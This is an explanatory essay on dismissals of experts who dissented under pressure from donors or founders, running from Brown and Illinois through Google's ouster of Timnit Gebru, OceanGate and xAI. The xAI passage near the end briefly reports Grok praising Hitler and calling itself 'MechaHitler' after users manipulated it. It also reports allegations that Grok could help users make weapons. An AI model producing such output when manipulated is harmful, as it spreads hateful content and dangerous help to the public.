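E. Benjamin Andrews, an economist and historian who was president of Brown University, supported free silver, as Edward Ross did at Stanford. In the summer of 1897, a committee of Brown's governing body told Andrews with unusual frankness that his public statements on silver had already cost the university gifts and legacies, and asked him to stop promoting those views. The committee named no donor or sum, but the rumoured donor was the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose son graduated from Brown that year.

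Andrews resigned, writing that without reasonable freedom of speech "the most ample endowment for an educational institution would have but little worth". Professors and alumni protested, and the governing body asked him to return. A biographical account from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, where Andrews later became chancellor, quotes a letter in which the trustees denied intending to rebuke him or restrain his freedom of opinion. That denial is hard to reconcile with the committee's request. Andrews withdrew his resignation but left in 1898 to run Chicago's public schools. The same account says he left mainly to help Brown in its search for endowments.

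Edward Bemis, an economist at the University of Chicago, had less support. Rockefeller's gifts had established the university. In 1894, during a national railroad strike, Bemis gave a speech that criticised both the railroads and the strikers. The university's president, William Rainey Harper, wrote to him that the speech had caused great annoyance and that Harper hardly dared enter the city's clubs. He told Bemis to be careful in public. Bemis lost his post in 1895. The university blamed his performance and denied that his opinions or its donors had played any part. No known letter shows Rockefeller asking for the dismissal. Harper's remark about the clubs suggests vaguer pressure from wealthy men whose goodwill he needed as president.

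### Steven Salaita at Illinois

In October 2013, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign offered Steven Salaita a tenured post in American Indian studies at $85,000 a year, subject to approval by its trustees. He accepted and resigned a tenured post at Virginia Tech. The trustees were not going to vote until September 2014, after he was due to start teaching, and everyone treated their approval as a formality. A faculty committee later looked for another case in which the trustees had intervened in a new tenured appointment and found none, according to *Academic Freedom and Tenure* (2015), the American Association of University Professors' report on the case.

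During the Gaza war in the summer of 2014, Salaita posted angry and often profane messages about Israel on Twitter. In June, after the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, he had written that he wished all West Bank settlers "would go missing". In other messages, he condemned antisemitism and expressed empathy for Israeli civilians. The chancellor, Phyllis Wise, learned of the tweets on 21 July and took them to the trustees three days later. On 1 August she wrote to Salaita that she would not put his appointment to the board. She later submitted it with a negative recommendation, and on 11 September the trustees rejected it by eight votes to one. At the same meeting they approved 120 other appointments in a single vote.

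Donor pressure is better documented here than in most cases because Illinois, as a public university, had to release about 280 pages of correspondence. One writer claimed to be a "multiple 6 figure donor" and promised to stop giving. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2015), which summarised the facts as Salaita alleged them, describes two more contacts. A donor gave Wise a two-page document about Salaita and, according to an email Wise wrote, said that the university's handling of the matter would be "very telling". A particularly wealthy donor asked to discuss the appointment with Wise, and they met on 1 August, the day of her letter to Salaita.

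Nobody has established what that donor said. Salaita accused Wise of destroying the two-page document; the university acknowledged that it had existed but could not find a copy. More evidence may have disappeared later. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Plaintiff's Motion for Leave to File a First Amended Complaint* (2015), filed by Salaita's lawyers, quotes an email in which Wise said that she and others were avoiding their university accounts because of the litigation, and that she was careful even with her private account and was "deleting after sending".

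Wise denied that Salaita's criticism of Israel had influenced her. She said she objected to the tone of his tweets, which made her doubt that students would feel comfortable in his classes. But she told the AAUP's investigators that she had neither sought nor received evidence of problems in his classes at Virginia Tech. The investigators also compared Salaita with Robert Weissberg, a political scientist at Illinois who had regularly spoken at a white supremacist group's meetings without being punished. They noted it was unclear whether anyone outside the university had ever demanded action against him. If nobody had, the difference in treatment suggests that the administration was responding to complaints more than to incivility.

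However, not all the complaints came from donors, and the tweets were crude enough to worry even a chancellor with no donors to consider. Wise and the trustees gave conflicting accounts of who had decided. She told Salaita that the board was unlikely to approve him, but its chairman, Christopher Kennedy, later said that the trustees had never been close to rejecting an appointment she recommended. Donors tried to influence the decision, but it is uncertain whether Wise would have sent the appointment to the board without their emails.

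Salaita sued, and in August 2015 Judge Harry Leinenweber let his main claims proceed, including breach of contract and retaliation for protected speech. The university argued that it had no contract with Salaita until the trustees voted. The judge replied that professors who had started teaching before the vote would then have had no contract either. But he dismissed the claims against the unnamed donors. He ruled that the First Amendment protected them even if they had threatened to withhold gifts unless the university broke its contract, because their campaign was peaceful and political and they were not the university's commercial competitors. On this reasoning, an expert may be able to sue an institution that gives in to donors but not the donors who pressured it.

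The parties settled that November. The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Authorize Settlement (Salaita v. Kennedy, et al.)* (2015) sets out payments to Salaita of $600,000, about seven years' salary, and $275,000 for his legal costs. He had to agree never to seek or accept a job at the university, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *University of Illinois, Steven Salaita settle litigation*. Illinois Public Media's *U of I* put the university's legal costs at $1.42 million by October, which brings the total to about $2.3 million.

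### Barry Lynn and Google's gifts to New America

New America is a Washington think tank founded in 1999. Over the next 18 years it received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt (the executive chairman of Google's parent company) and Schmidt's family foundation, according to The New York Times' *Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant* (2017). Schmidt chaired New America's board until 2016, and the main conference room was still called the "Eric Schmidt Ideas Lab" in the summer of 2017.

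Barry Lynn ran New America's Open Markets programme, which studied monopolies and criticised large technology companies. In June 2016 he organised a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren was to speak against corporate concentration. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, wrote to him that the organisation was trying to expand its relationship with Google and told him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". Lynn replied that the event was public and that his team did not usually warn companies about its work, according to The Intercept (2017), which obtained his side of the correspondence.

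A year later, European regulators fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn's team published a 150-word statement praising the fine. By Lynn's account, Schmidt then told Slaughter he was displeased. The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later. The organisation attributed the removal to an unrelated internal problem. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. She said the decision was not based on the content of his work, but also accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole".

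Slaughter offered Lynn two months to set up on his own, with an agreed public explanation and a promise by both sides not to criticise each other. He took the story to *The New York Times*, and New America dismissed him on the day the paper published it. That day a vice-president called his departure a "mutual decision", but Slaughter (2017) said in *New America's Response to the New York Times* that Lynn had repeatedly refused to meet standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". She called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for his removal "absolutely false".

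Nearly everything known about Schmidt's conversation with Slaughter comes from people who did not hear it. In Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), Sarah Miller, a member of Lynn's team, relayed what Slaughter had told Lynn about it. Google denied any part in the decision and, according to New America, continued to fund the think tank. A spokeswoman would not deny that Schmidt was displeased, but told The Intercept, in *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017), that "displeasure and pressure are two totally different things". That may have been true for Schmidt, but the difference was smaller for Slaughter, who had to raise the money. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) reports that New America had no endowment and was forecasting an $11 million fall in its net assets for 2017.

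Slaughter's explanation is also hard to separate from the donors. In her emails, she faulted Lynn for not warning colleagues when his work might affect other programmes, and one of the main ways it could do so was by offending their funders. At a staff meeting after his dismissal, she said that courtesy required giving donors a "heads-up" about bad news. She later said that there had never been a rule on this, and New America decided not to adopt one. In a similar earlier incident, the head of a battery company raised the idea of funding New America while complaining about a fellow's reporting on the company, and Slaughter passed the objections to the fellow's editor. She later apologised to him.

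The board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. He reported that most employees he spoke to felt confident of its intellectual independence and that people did not attribute Lynn's departure to funders. His findings count against Lynn's account, but the interviewees included staff who still depended on Slaughter and the same donors. One interviewee also told him that the organisation sometimes fired its internal critics. New America then began publishing the amount and purpose of each gift. Lynn's team continued as the independent Open Markets Institute. Slaughter remained chief executive until June 2026, according to Princeton University's *Anne-Marie Slaughter*.

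### Valentina Azarova at Toronto

In August 2020, a three-person committee at the University of Toronto's law faculty unanimously chose Valentina Azarova to direct its International Human Rights Program. Azarova was an international lawyer whose academic work included criticism of Israel's human rights record. Someone leaked her name to the Centre for Israel and Jewish Affairs, an advocacy group. According to Human Rights Watch's account of the later official review, one of the group's officials then advised David Spiro, a major donor to the university and former member of the group's board, to warn the university's leaders. Spiro, a judge of Canada's tax court and a graduate of the university, raised his concern with an assistant vice-president, and it reached the dean of law, Edward Iacobucci. Within days, the dean ended Azarova's candidacy.

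The university stood to lose the goodwill of a major donor, but it denied that outside influence had affected its decision. It said that Azarova, who was not a Canadian citizen, could not get a work permit in time, and that it had never made her an offer. Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out that internal emails in the press referred to an "offer", and that the faculty had been preparing a temporary contract to get round the permit problem. A member of the hiring panel left his job with the programme, and the whole faculty advisory committee resigned.

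The university commissioned a review from Thomas Cromwell, a retired justice of Canada's Supreme Court. The Varsity (2021) reported that he confirmed Spiro's approach, but according to Law Times' *Cromwell report*, he accepted that immigration problems had decided the matter and found that the faculty had made no formal offer. The University of Toronto's *President's Response to the Independent Review of the Search Process* (2021) quotes his conclusion that he "would not draw the inference that external influence played any role". The university's news service went further in *U of T responds to independent review of search process* (2021), announcing that external influence "played no role", although Cromwell's decision not to infer influence did not establish that there was none.

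Critics used the events Cromwell described to argue against his conclusion. Independent Jewish Voices Canada's *Open Letter to UofT on the Hiring Scandal* conceded that he had not found improper influence on the dean's final decision, but argued that his account confirmed an attempt at it. Censure UofT's *What happened at the Faculty of Law?* called Cromwell's report inaccurate and misleading. The critics are right about the attempt, and the timing gives them reason to suspect that it worked. But the dean gave a specific explanation, and Cromwell was able to question the people involved. In a separate review, Canada's judicial council found that Spiro had made "serious mistakes" but left him on the bench, according to the campaign group Just Peace Advocates.

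On 22 April 2021, the Canadian Association of University Teachers censured the university, asking academics not to accept jobs, honours or speaking invitations there. That September, the law faculty offered Azarova the post. She declined it, expecting further attacks on her work. The association suspended the censure, then lifted it in November.

### The Declaration of 1915 and the Statement of 1940

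American professors had begun to defend themselves against such pressure a century earlier, after the dismissals of Bemis, Ross and others. They disagreed about how much freedom to claim. Haberler (2013), in *Liberty but not License*, found that between 1890 and 1910 social scientists and humanists more often wanted unlimited individual freedom, while natural scientists and senior scholars preferred freedom with professional limits. The AAUP's 1915 Declaration offered something to both groups by proposing that professors be free from the control of trustees and donors but answer to one another for incompetence or misconduct. The committee that wrote it warned that if the profession did not remove its unfit members, others would.

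Universities put this bargain into practice by requiring peer review before dismissal, and made it last by granting tenure, an appointment with no fixed end. The Declaration proposed tenure for professors and associate professors, and for other teachers above the rank of instructor after ten years of service. The 1940 Statement limited the probationary period to seven years. It also required written charges, a chance for the accused to answer them with an adviser present, and a full record of the hearing.

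These rules limit donor pressure by restricting how an administrator can act on a complaint. A president can no longer dismiss a tenured professor alone, and a donor's anger is not grounds for dismissal. The president must give another reason and defend it before people who do not raise money for the university. The rules also give a president who wants to resist a donor an excuse for refusing, which David Starr Jordan did not have at Stanford in 1900.

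The rules on extramural speech took longer to settle. The 1940 Statement promised professors freedom from discipline but also called for accuracy and restraint, and the two were hard to reconcile. An interpretation adopted soon afterwards let a university bring charges if a professor's public remarks raised "grave doubts" about fitness for the post, which left room for punishing unpopular opinions. In 1960 the University of Illinois dismissed Leo Koch, an assistant professor of biology, after he published a letter that appeared to condone premarital sex among students. The trustees objected to the letter's language and tone as well as its contents. The AAUP's investigators responded that "irresponsibility" was so vague a standard that universities would probably use it only against unorthodox opinions.

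In 1964, the AAUP narrowed the rule so that an opinion a professor expresses as a citizen can justify dismissal only if it clearly demonstrates unfitness for the post. The university must also consider the professor's whole record. A historian who insulted a politician would pass this test, but one who publicly denied a well-documented massacre might fail it, since the denial would suggest incompetence in the subject.

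### How a dismissal hearing works

The AAUP also publishes recommended regulations, which universities can adopt or alter. In outline, a dismissal under them proceeds as follows:

1. Administrators discuss the problem with the professor and try to reach a settlement.
2. If that fails, an elected faculty committee makes informal inquiries and advises whether to begin formal proceedings. The president does not have to follow the advice.
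3. The president or a delegate sends the professor written charges that are specific enough to answer. The university may suspend the professor in the meantime only if there is a threat of immediate harm, and must continue to pay the salary.
4. An elected faculty committee prepares a hearing and gives the professor at least 20 days' notice. Members with a bias or a personal interest withdraw, and each side can challenge a limited number of others.
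5. At the hearing, the professor can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the university's witnesses. The university must prove adequate cause by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil courts require.
6. The committee reports its findings to the president. A president who rejects them has to give written reasons and let the committee and the professor respond before the case goes to the governing board.
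7. The board reviews the record of the hearing. It either accepts the committee's decision or returns the case with specific objections. After the committee has reconsidered, the board makes the final decision.

At the fifth step, Wise would have needed evidence that Salaita treated students badly, and she had none. Illinois avoided the hearing by treating him as not yet appointed. The University of Illinois Senate's Committee on Academic Freedom and Tenure, the faculty body that investigated, called him "more than an applicant and less than an employee". It thought he had a professor's freedom of speech but no right to a dismissal hearing. The AAUP rejected this distinction because a freedom that an administrator can override without a hearing gives little protection.

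Even after a full hearing, the board makes the final decision. It can overrule the professors to please a donor, but only after it has stated its objections and let the committee reconsider. Teachers on short contracts have less protection, since a university can often let the contract expire. A donor can also influence whom a university hires, and dismissal hearings do not protect candidates who never received an offer.

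### Whether censure changes institutions

The AAUP cannot force a university to follow these rules. Its main sanction is censure, which NPR Illinois' *UI Censured For Dismissing Salaita* (2015) describes as a way of informing academics worldwide that an administration has not kept to recognised principles of academic freedom and tenure. Censure does not directly take away a university's money or legal powers, but it threatens the university's reputation among the people it wants to hire.

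Between 1938 and 2002, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) placed 183 institutions on its censure list. In 2024 the list had 59 names, so at least 124 of the 183 had been removed by then. The AAUP normally expects an institution to correct its rules and offer some redress before lifting a censure, so most of those removed probably made changes. The count does not show how many would have made them anyway, or how they later treated unpopular professors.

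Some universities acted to avoid censure by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). In 1959 George Washington University withdrew an appointment from Richard Reichard, who had refused to answer questions from a congressional committee. After the AAUP investigated, the university paid his salary for the full term and rewrote its regulations on tenure and appointments, and the AAUP did not censure it.

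Illinois is a less encouraging example. The AAUP censured it over Koch in 1963 and lifted the censure in 1967, yet half a century later the university rejected Salaita for the tone of his public remarks. The AAUP censured it again in June 2015 and lifted that censure in 2017. By then the university had also faced a lawsuit, a boycott by more than 5,000 scholars and votes of no confidence from 16 departments, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the censure.

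The Toronto case is better evidence. The university held its position through seven months of resignations and press coverage, then offered Azarova the job within five months of the censure. By then, the law faculty also had a new dean and the original deadline for a work permit had passed. Still, the Canadian association had asked academics to stay away from the university until it acted, and the offer was the remedy its critics had wanted. The dispute also showed how narrow the usual protections are, because the directorship was a professional staff post, not a professorship, and Azarova would not have had tenure even if she had started work.

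### Why think tanks and companies did not adopt it

Professors' rules did not have the same justification or means of enforcement outside universities. The 1915 Declaration based its argument on the university being a public trust, which a company does not claim to be. Think tanks are closer to a public trust because they ask legislators and journalists to trust their findings, but many also exist to promote a point of view.

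The 1940 Statement needed an employers' organisation to agree to it, and the colleges had one. They also recruited from a profession whose members moved between universities, judged one another's work and read the censure list. Think tanks hire from government, journalism and political campaigns as well as universities, so no single profession can warn recruits away. A company can offer researchers pay and equipment that may outweigh a professional association's disapproval.

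Tenure also commits an employer to decades of salary, which suits an institution with tuition income and an endowment better than one that depends on short grants. New America's programme directors had to raise their own funds. Phil Longman, who worked there for 18 years and left with Lynn, told Cohen that people who were not "fundable" eventually left. In such an organisation, a donor can end a researcher's job by declining to renew a grant, and there may be no dismissal for colleagues to review.

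The First Amendment restrains public employers, not private ones. Salaita could bring a free-speech claim because Illinois is a public university, but Lynn could not because he worked for a private organisation. After Lynn left, New America set up a committee on "reputation and risk" and told donors more clearly that it would keep its editorial independence. Neither measure entitles a researcher to a hearing before colleagues when the chief executive wants to dismiss them.

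## Dismissals at companies controlled by a founder

New America's chief executive needed Google's money. At a company with a controlling founder, the chief executive needs the founder's votes, or is the founder. A founder may order a critic's dismissal, may learn of it and let it stand, or may have no known part in it. Large companies routinely dismiss people without their founders hearing of it, so a founder's power to dismiss people does not prove that the founder ordered or allowed a particular dismissal. A critic needs a document or a witness to show that the founder ordered it, but need only prove that the founder knew and could have stopped it to show that the founder allowed it.

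### Google and the paper on language models

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, still held most of the votes in its parent company in 2020, but they had given up their executive posts a year earlier. No evidence has emerged that either took part in the dispute over Timnit Gebru.

Gebru was a computer scientist known for showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on Black women than on white men. She joined Google in September 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Two years later, she and Mitchell began a paper with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, one of Bender's students, and three Google colleagues. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the drawbacks of large language models, AI systems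 trained on huge quantities of text. When she told him about the draft in October 2020, he replied that he would learn from reading it.

The paper contained no new experiments. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), which MIT Technology Review published after obtaining the draft, identifies four main concerns. The draft argued that training the models used a great deal of energy and money, that their training data was too large for anyone to check for racist or sexist language, that they drew research effort away from systems that might understand language, and that their fluent text could easily mislead people. It mentioned BERT, a Google model that helped run the company's search engine, more than a dozen times.

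In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing criticisms of the paper and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. According to Gebru, the criticisms included that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually". Gebru sent back six pages of questions and asked how she could revise the paper.

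Dean later gave two reasons for rejecting the paper, in an email that Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that reviewers got one day's notice when Google required two weeks. Gebru wrote that she had asked more than 30 researchers for comments and had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she started writing. Both accounts may be right, since comments from colleagues are not a formal review.

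The complaint about missing research is harder to accept as a reason for withdrawing a paper. The draft had 128 references and discussed several attempts to make models smaller and to measure their bias, although it described these attempts as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Authors can usually add missing citations in a revision. The group had submitted the paper to a conference, which later accepted it.

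Google had added another check on research that year, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Reporters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through it.

Dean described the rejection in his email as the decision "that Megan and I ultimately made", which shows who was formally responsible but not who wanted the paper stopped. Kacholia had told Gebru that product leaders and others inside the company found the work unacceptable, without naming them. One employee familiar with the review process told Simonite that resistance to research grew as the research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival teams working on responsible AI resented the competition. Dean's friendly reply in October is some evidence that the objection began with someone else.

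### Whether Gebru resigned

On Tuesday 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave once she had had time to make sure her team was stable. In the second, to a mailing list for women in Google's AI laboratory and their allies, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results, and suggested looking for ways to apply outside pressure.

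Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions. She wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", and that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's access to her work email while she was on holiday. Dean told staff that the company accepted her decision to resign, but Gebru said it had fired her.

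Google's claim that Gebru resigned had some basis, because she had written that she would leave if it refused her conditions, and it did refuse them. But she had proposed agreeing on a later date, and Google ended her employment immediately. It justified the haste by citing her conduct, which is a reason to dismiss someone but is irrelevant to accepting a resignation. Bengio, her manager, did not know of any resignation, according to Vice's *Google’s firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. It is fairest to say that Gebru made a conditional offer to resign and Google turned it into a dismissal. David Starr Jordan had done much the same with Edward Ross's resignation at Stanford.

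The motive for dismissing Gebru was also mixed. She was an expert objecting to the suppression of research in her field, but she had also clashed with managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees. She and a colleague had once hired lawyers after Google's lawyers left them to deal with a defamation threat from a man they had reported for harassment. Some colleagues found her confrontational, and one told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Google said managers had been guarded about their objections to the paper because they feared she would spread them around the company. Her email to the mailing list may therefore have affected the timing of her dismissal more than the paper did.

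### Mitchell's files

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had led to Gebru's removal and said so publicly. She then wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents of discrimination. In January 2021 Google locked her account. Google alleged in a statement, quoted in Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021), that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several external accounts.

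Google dismissed her on 19 February. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that the company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about "race and gender equity". Her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, had said when she was suspended that it was concerned about retaliation.

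Google's explanation for dismissing Mitchell is stronger than its explanation in Gebru's case. It named a specific act, it gave much the same account in January and February, and many employers would dismiss someone for sending thousands of internal files to outside accounts. The explanation could still be a pretext if Google was more lenient with employees who moved files and had not criticised the company, but no such comparison is public. Like other people who suspect discrimination, Mitchell wanted evidence that was on her employer's computers, and collecting it gave Google a reason to dismiss her. Google did not say which executive made the decision.

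### The protest and the new review rules

More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 outsiders signed a protest letter within days of Gebru's departure. On 16 December her former team sent its own demands to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) report in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* that the team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job, remove Kacholia from the team's chain of command and commit publicly to academic integrity. The team wrote that its research had to be able to "contest the company's short-term interests".

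Pichai had already promised to look into what happened. In an email quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, he wrote that Google needed to accept responsibility for the fact that a leader of "immense talent left Google unhappily". Gebru objected that he regretted the effect on the company but had not apologised for what the company did to her.

The inquiry ended on the day Google dismissed Mitchell. Dean told staff that the company should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity", according to NDTV, and apologised for that, though not to Gebru directly. Google said it would consider diversity goals in executives' performance reviews and more than double the staff who worked on retaining employees. It also planned to have human resources staff review "sensitive" departures, according to Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*. Gebru did not return to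 the team. Bengio resigned after 14 years of AI work at Google, and David Baker, a director who had been there for 16 years, left in protest at Gebru's treatment.

Google also promised to revise its research review procedure before July 2021, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021). Dean said the existing process had too many overlapping parts and did not make clear what counted as sensitive. Under the new one, authors would know what steps to take and who was accountable for each. This addressed one of Gebru's complaints, that she had never learned who reviewed her paper. But a source at Google told Simonite that research on sensitive or commercial topics would also need more input from lawyers and product teams, the people Gebru suspected of blocking her paper.

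Another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had already complained in a long internal email that the lawyers had altered a paper on language models so that it played down the problems it reported and no longer mentioned Google's own technology. He compared their intervention to "Big Brother stepping in". A clearer procedure can make such editing more predictable without letting researchers refuse it.

### Lochridge and the Titan submersible

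Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate, a small company in Washington State, and was its chief executive. The company was building Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull, to carry paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, was OceanGate's director of marine operations.

In January 2018, Lochridge inspected Titan and gave his superiors a written report on its faults. He described the main ones in a later court filing. Nobody had scanned the hull for gaps or weak bonding between its layers. The viewport's manufacturer would certify it only to 1,300 metres, about a third of the planned depth. OceanGate intended to rely on sensors to detect the sound of hull damage, but Lochridge argued that they might give a warning only milliseconds before the hull collapsed.

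Rush and other managers met Lochridge the next day. According to a transcript the US Coast Guard published years later, Rush told him that he did not want anyone at the company who was uncomfortable with what it was doing. OceanGate then dismissed Lochridge. The report may not have been Rush's only reason, because the two men had also fallen out in 2016, when Rush got another submersible stuck at a shipwreck and Lochridge had to take over the controls. Still, Rush's role in the dismissal is better documented than that of any other founder in these company cases.

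OceanGate said it dismissed Lochridge because he was not an engineer and would not accept its lead engineer's assurances that the design was safe. An employer can reasonably expect a pilot to defer to engineers on some questions, but this is less reasonable when the pilot has asked for a test the company has not done, because the engineers' assurances depend on the missing results.

In February 2018, Lochridge complained to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which investigates complaints under a federal law forbidding retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. OSHA could decide whether the company had punished him unlawfully, but the vessel's safety was a matter for the Coast Guard. At a Coast Guard hearing in 2024, Lochridge said that OSHA told him after eight months that it had not started on his case and had 11 others to handle first.

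Meanwhile, OceanGate sued Lochridge and his wife that summer, accusing him of breach of contract, fraud, misuse of trade secrets and discussing confidential information with others. Lochridge filed a counterclaim for wrongful dismissal, in which he described Titan's faults. He had used the channel that the law provided, and as a result had to pay for lawyers while he waited for OSHA to process his complaint. The parties settled in November, and he withdrew the complaint without a ruling on whether the company had retaliated.

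Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the *Titanic*, killing Rush and the four other people on board. The hull that Lochridge had inspected cracked in 2019, and OceanGate replaced it. His report did not predict the failure of the replacement hull, but his broader objection, that the company was not testing and certifying the vessel properly, applied to both hulls.

In findings published in August 2025, the Coast Guard's board of investigation blamed the disaster mainly on OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection of Titan. It also described a toxic workplace in which the company used dismissals of senior staff, and the threat of more, to discourage people from raising safety concerns. The investigators called the slow handling of Lochridge's complaint, and poor communication between OSHA and the Coast Guard, a missed opportunity for the government to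 intervene. They thought early action might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its plans for the *Titanic*. A prompt ruling on Lochridge's job would not by itself have stopped the dives, but the Coast Guard might have stopped them if it had acted on the information in his complaint.

### The SpaceX open letter

Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX, ran it and held most of its votes. In June 2022, after news reports of sexual harassment allegations at the company, a group of employees sent management an open letter about his posts on Twitter. They called his behaviour an embarrassment to the company and asked it to distance itself from him and define unacceptable conduct. The group included engineers, but the letter was about their workplace, not rocketry, so they were dissenting employees more than dissenting experts. Their case still shows how an employee can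 challenge a dismissal by a company that Musk controls.

SpaceX dismissed four of the employees who wrote the letter the day after it circulated. The company said it did so because of their part in "conceiving, writing, and distributing the Open Letter" (Santiago, 2026, *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*). Human resources staff then questioned other employees, and four more admitted that they had helped. SpaceX dismissed them too. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, told staff that the letter was overreaching activism and had pressured colleagues to sign something that did not reflect their views.

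All eight later sued SpaceX and Musk, alleging that he had personally ordered the dismissals. SpaceX denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet examined the evidence. If the allegation is true, Musk himself decided to dismiss people who had complained about him. SpaceX openly said that it was dismissing them for the letter, so the dispute was over whether the law protected what they had done.

The eight first took their case to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces most private-sector workers' right to act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In 2024 the board's lawyers issued a complaint accusing SpaceX of dismissing the eight unlawfully. SpaceX then sued the board, arguing that its structure was unconstitutional because the law made its members and judges too hard to remove. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld orders that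 halted the board's proceedings.

SpaceX also argued that it belonged under the National Mediation Board, which oversees railways and airlines. The labour board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, had rejected this argument. President Trump dismissed her in January 2025, and SpaceX asked her successors to reconsider. According to the National Law Review's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026), the mediation board sided with SpaceX on 14 January 2026, reasoning that "space transport includes air travel". The engineers had objected that SpaceX, unlike an airline, carried only "hand-picked customers", but the mediation board pointed out that anyone could email the company to ask about buying a trip.

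The labour board dropped the case on 9 February. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026), the law for railway and airline workers has no equivalent protection for collective action, so current SpaceX employees also lost that protection. Musk worked in the Trump administration for part of 2025, but there is no public evidence that he influenced either agency.

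That left the eight with their claims under California law, including harassment and retaliation. SpaceX wanted to move these to private arbitration, which all eight had accepted in their employment contracts. A 2021 federal law lets workers who allege sexual harassment go to court despite such a contract. SpaceX argued that the workers first had to show that the facts they alleged could amount to harassment. On 10 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled two to one that alleging harassment was enough. The court also kept the retaliation claims out of arbitration because the workers said that SpaceX had punished them for opposing harassment.

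The dissenting judge warned that anyone could now escape arbitration by calling a dispute sexual harassment. The ruling settled only that the eight could take their case to court instead of arbitration. More than four years after the dismissals, nobody had decided whether they were lawful. If the letter had been about rocket safety, the 2021 law would not have helped the eight, and an arbitrator would probably have heard their claims in private.

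### De Kraker at xAI

Musk also founded the AI developer xAI, in 2023. In February 2025 an xAI employee, Benjamin De Kraker, used Musk's social network, X, to post his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put xAI's then unreleased Grok 3 below several models from its competitor OpenAI, and marked Grok 3's place as provisional.

By De Kraker's account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, saying that his mention of Grok 3 disclosed confidential information. He refused and resigned. He pointed out that he had labelled the ranking as his opinion and that Musk himself had often talked about Grok 3 in public. xAI is not known to have replied publicly in any detail, so only De Kraker's version is available.

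If De Kraker's account is accurate, the confidentiality argument was weak, because Musk had already disclosed the model's existence. xAI may have had a better, unstated reason, since an employee who ranks an unreleased product can seem to be revealing its test results even if he is only guessing. De Kraker did not say that Musk ordered the deletion. A manager could have demanded it without such an order, given that Musk promotes xAI's products daily on the network where De Kraker posted.

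### Devin Kim's lawsuit

In Devin Kim's account of his dismissal from xAI, Musk was an ally who did not help. Kim, a software engineer, joined in April 2024, when the company had around 30 employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. After his promotion that December, he reported to Jimmy Ba, one of Musk's co-founders. xAI dismissed Kim on 15 September 2025. He filed suit in California on 9 June 2026 against xAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February.

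The details are allegations from the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. Kim says he repeatedly warned Ba and others from December 2024 that xAI was spending too little on safety and that its chatbot, Grok, might help users make bombs or biological weapons. He proposed training Grok to refuse dangerous requests and introducing stronger tests. Ba allegedly told him that "AI safety is useless" and, on another occasion, that AI "will kill us all anyway".

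In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Kim's lawyers attribute the episode to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias. Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. In August he wrote a report concluding that Grok treated some racial groups worse than others. He sent it to the legal department, and Ba received a copy.

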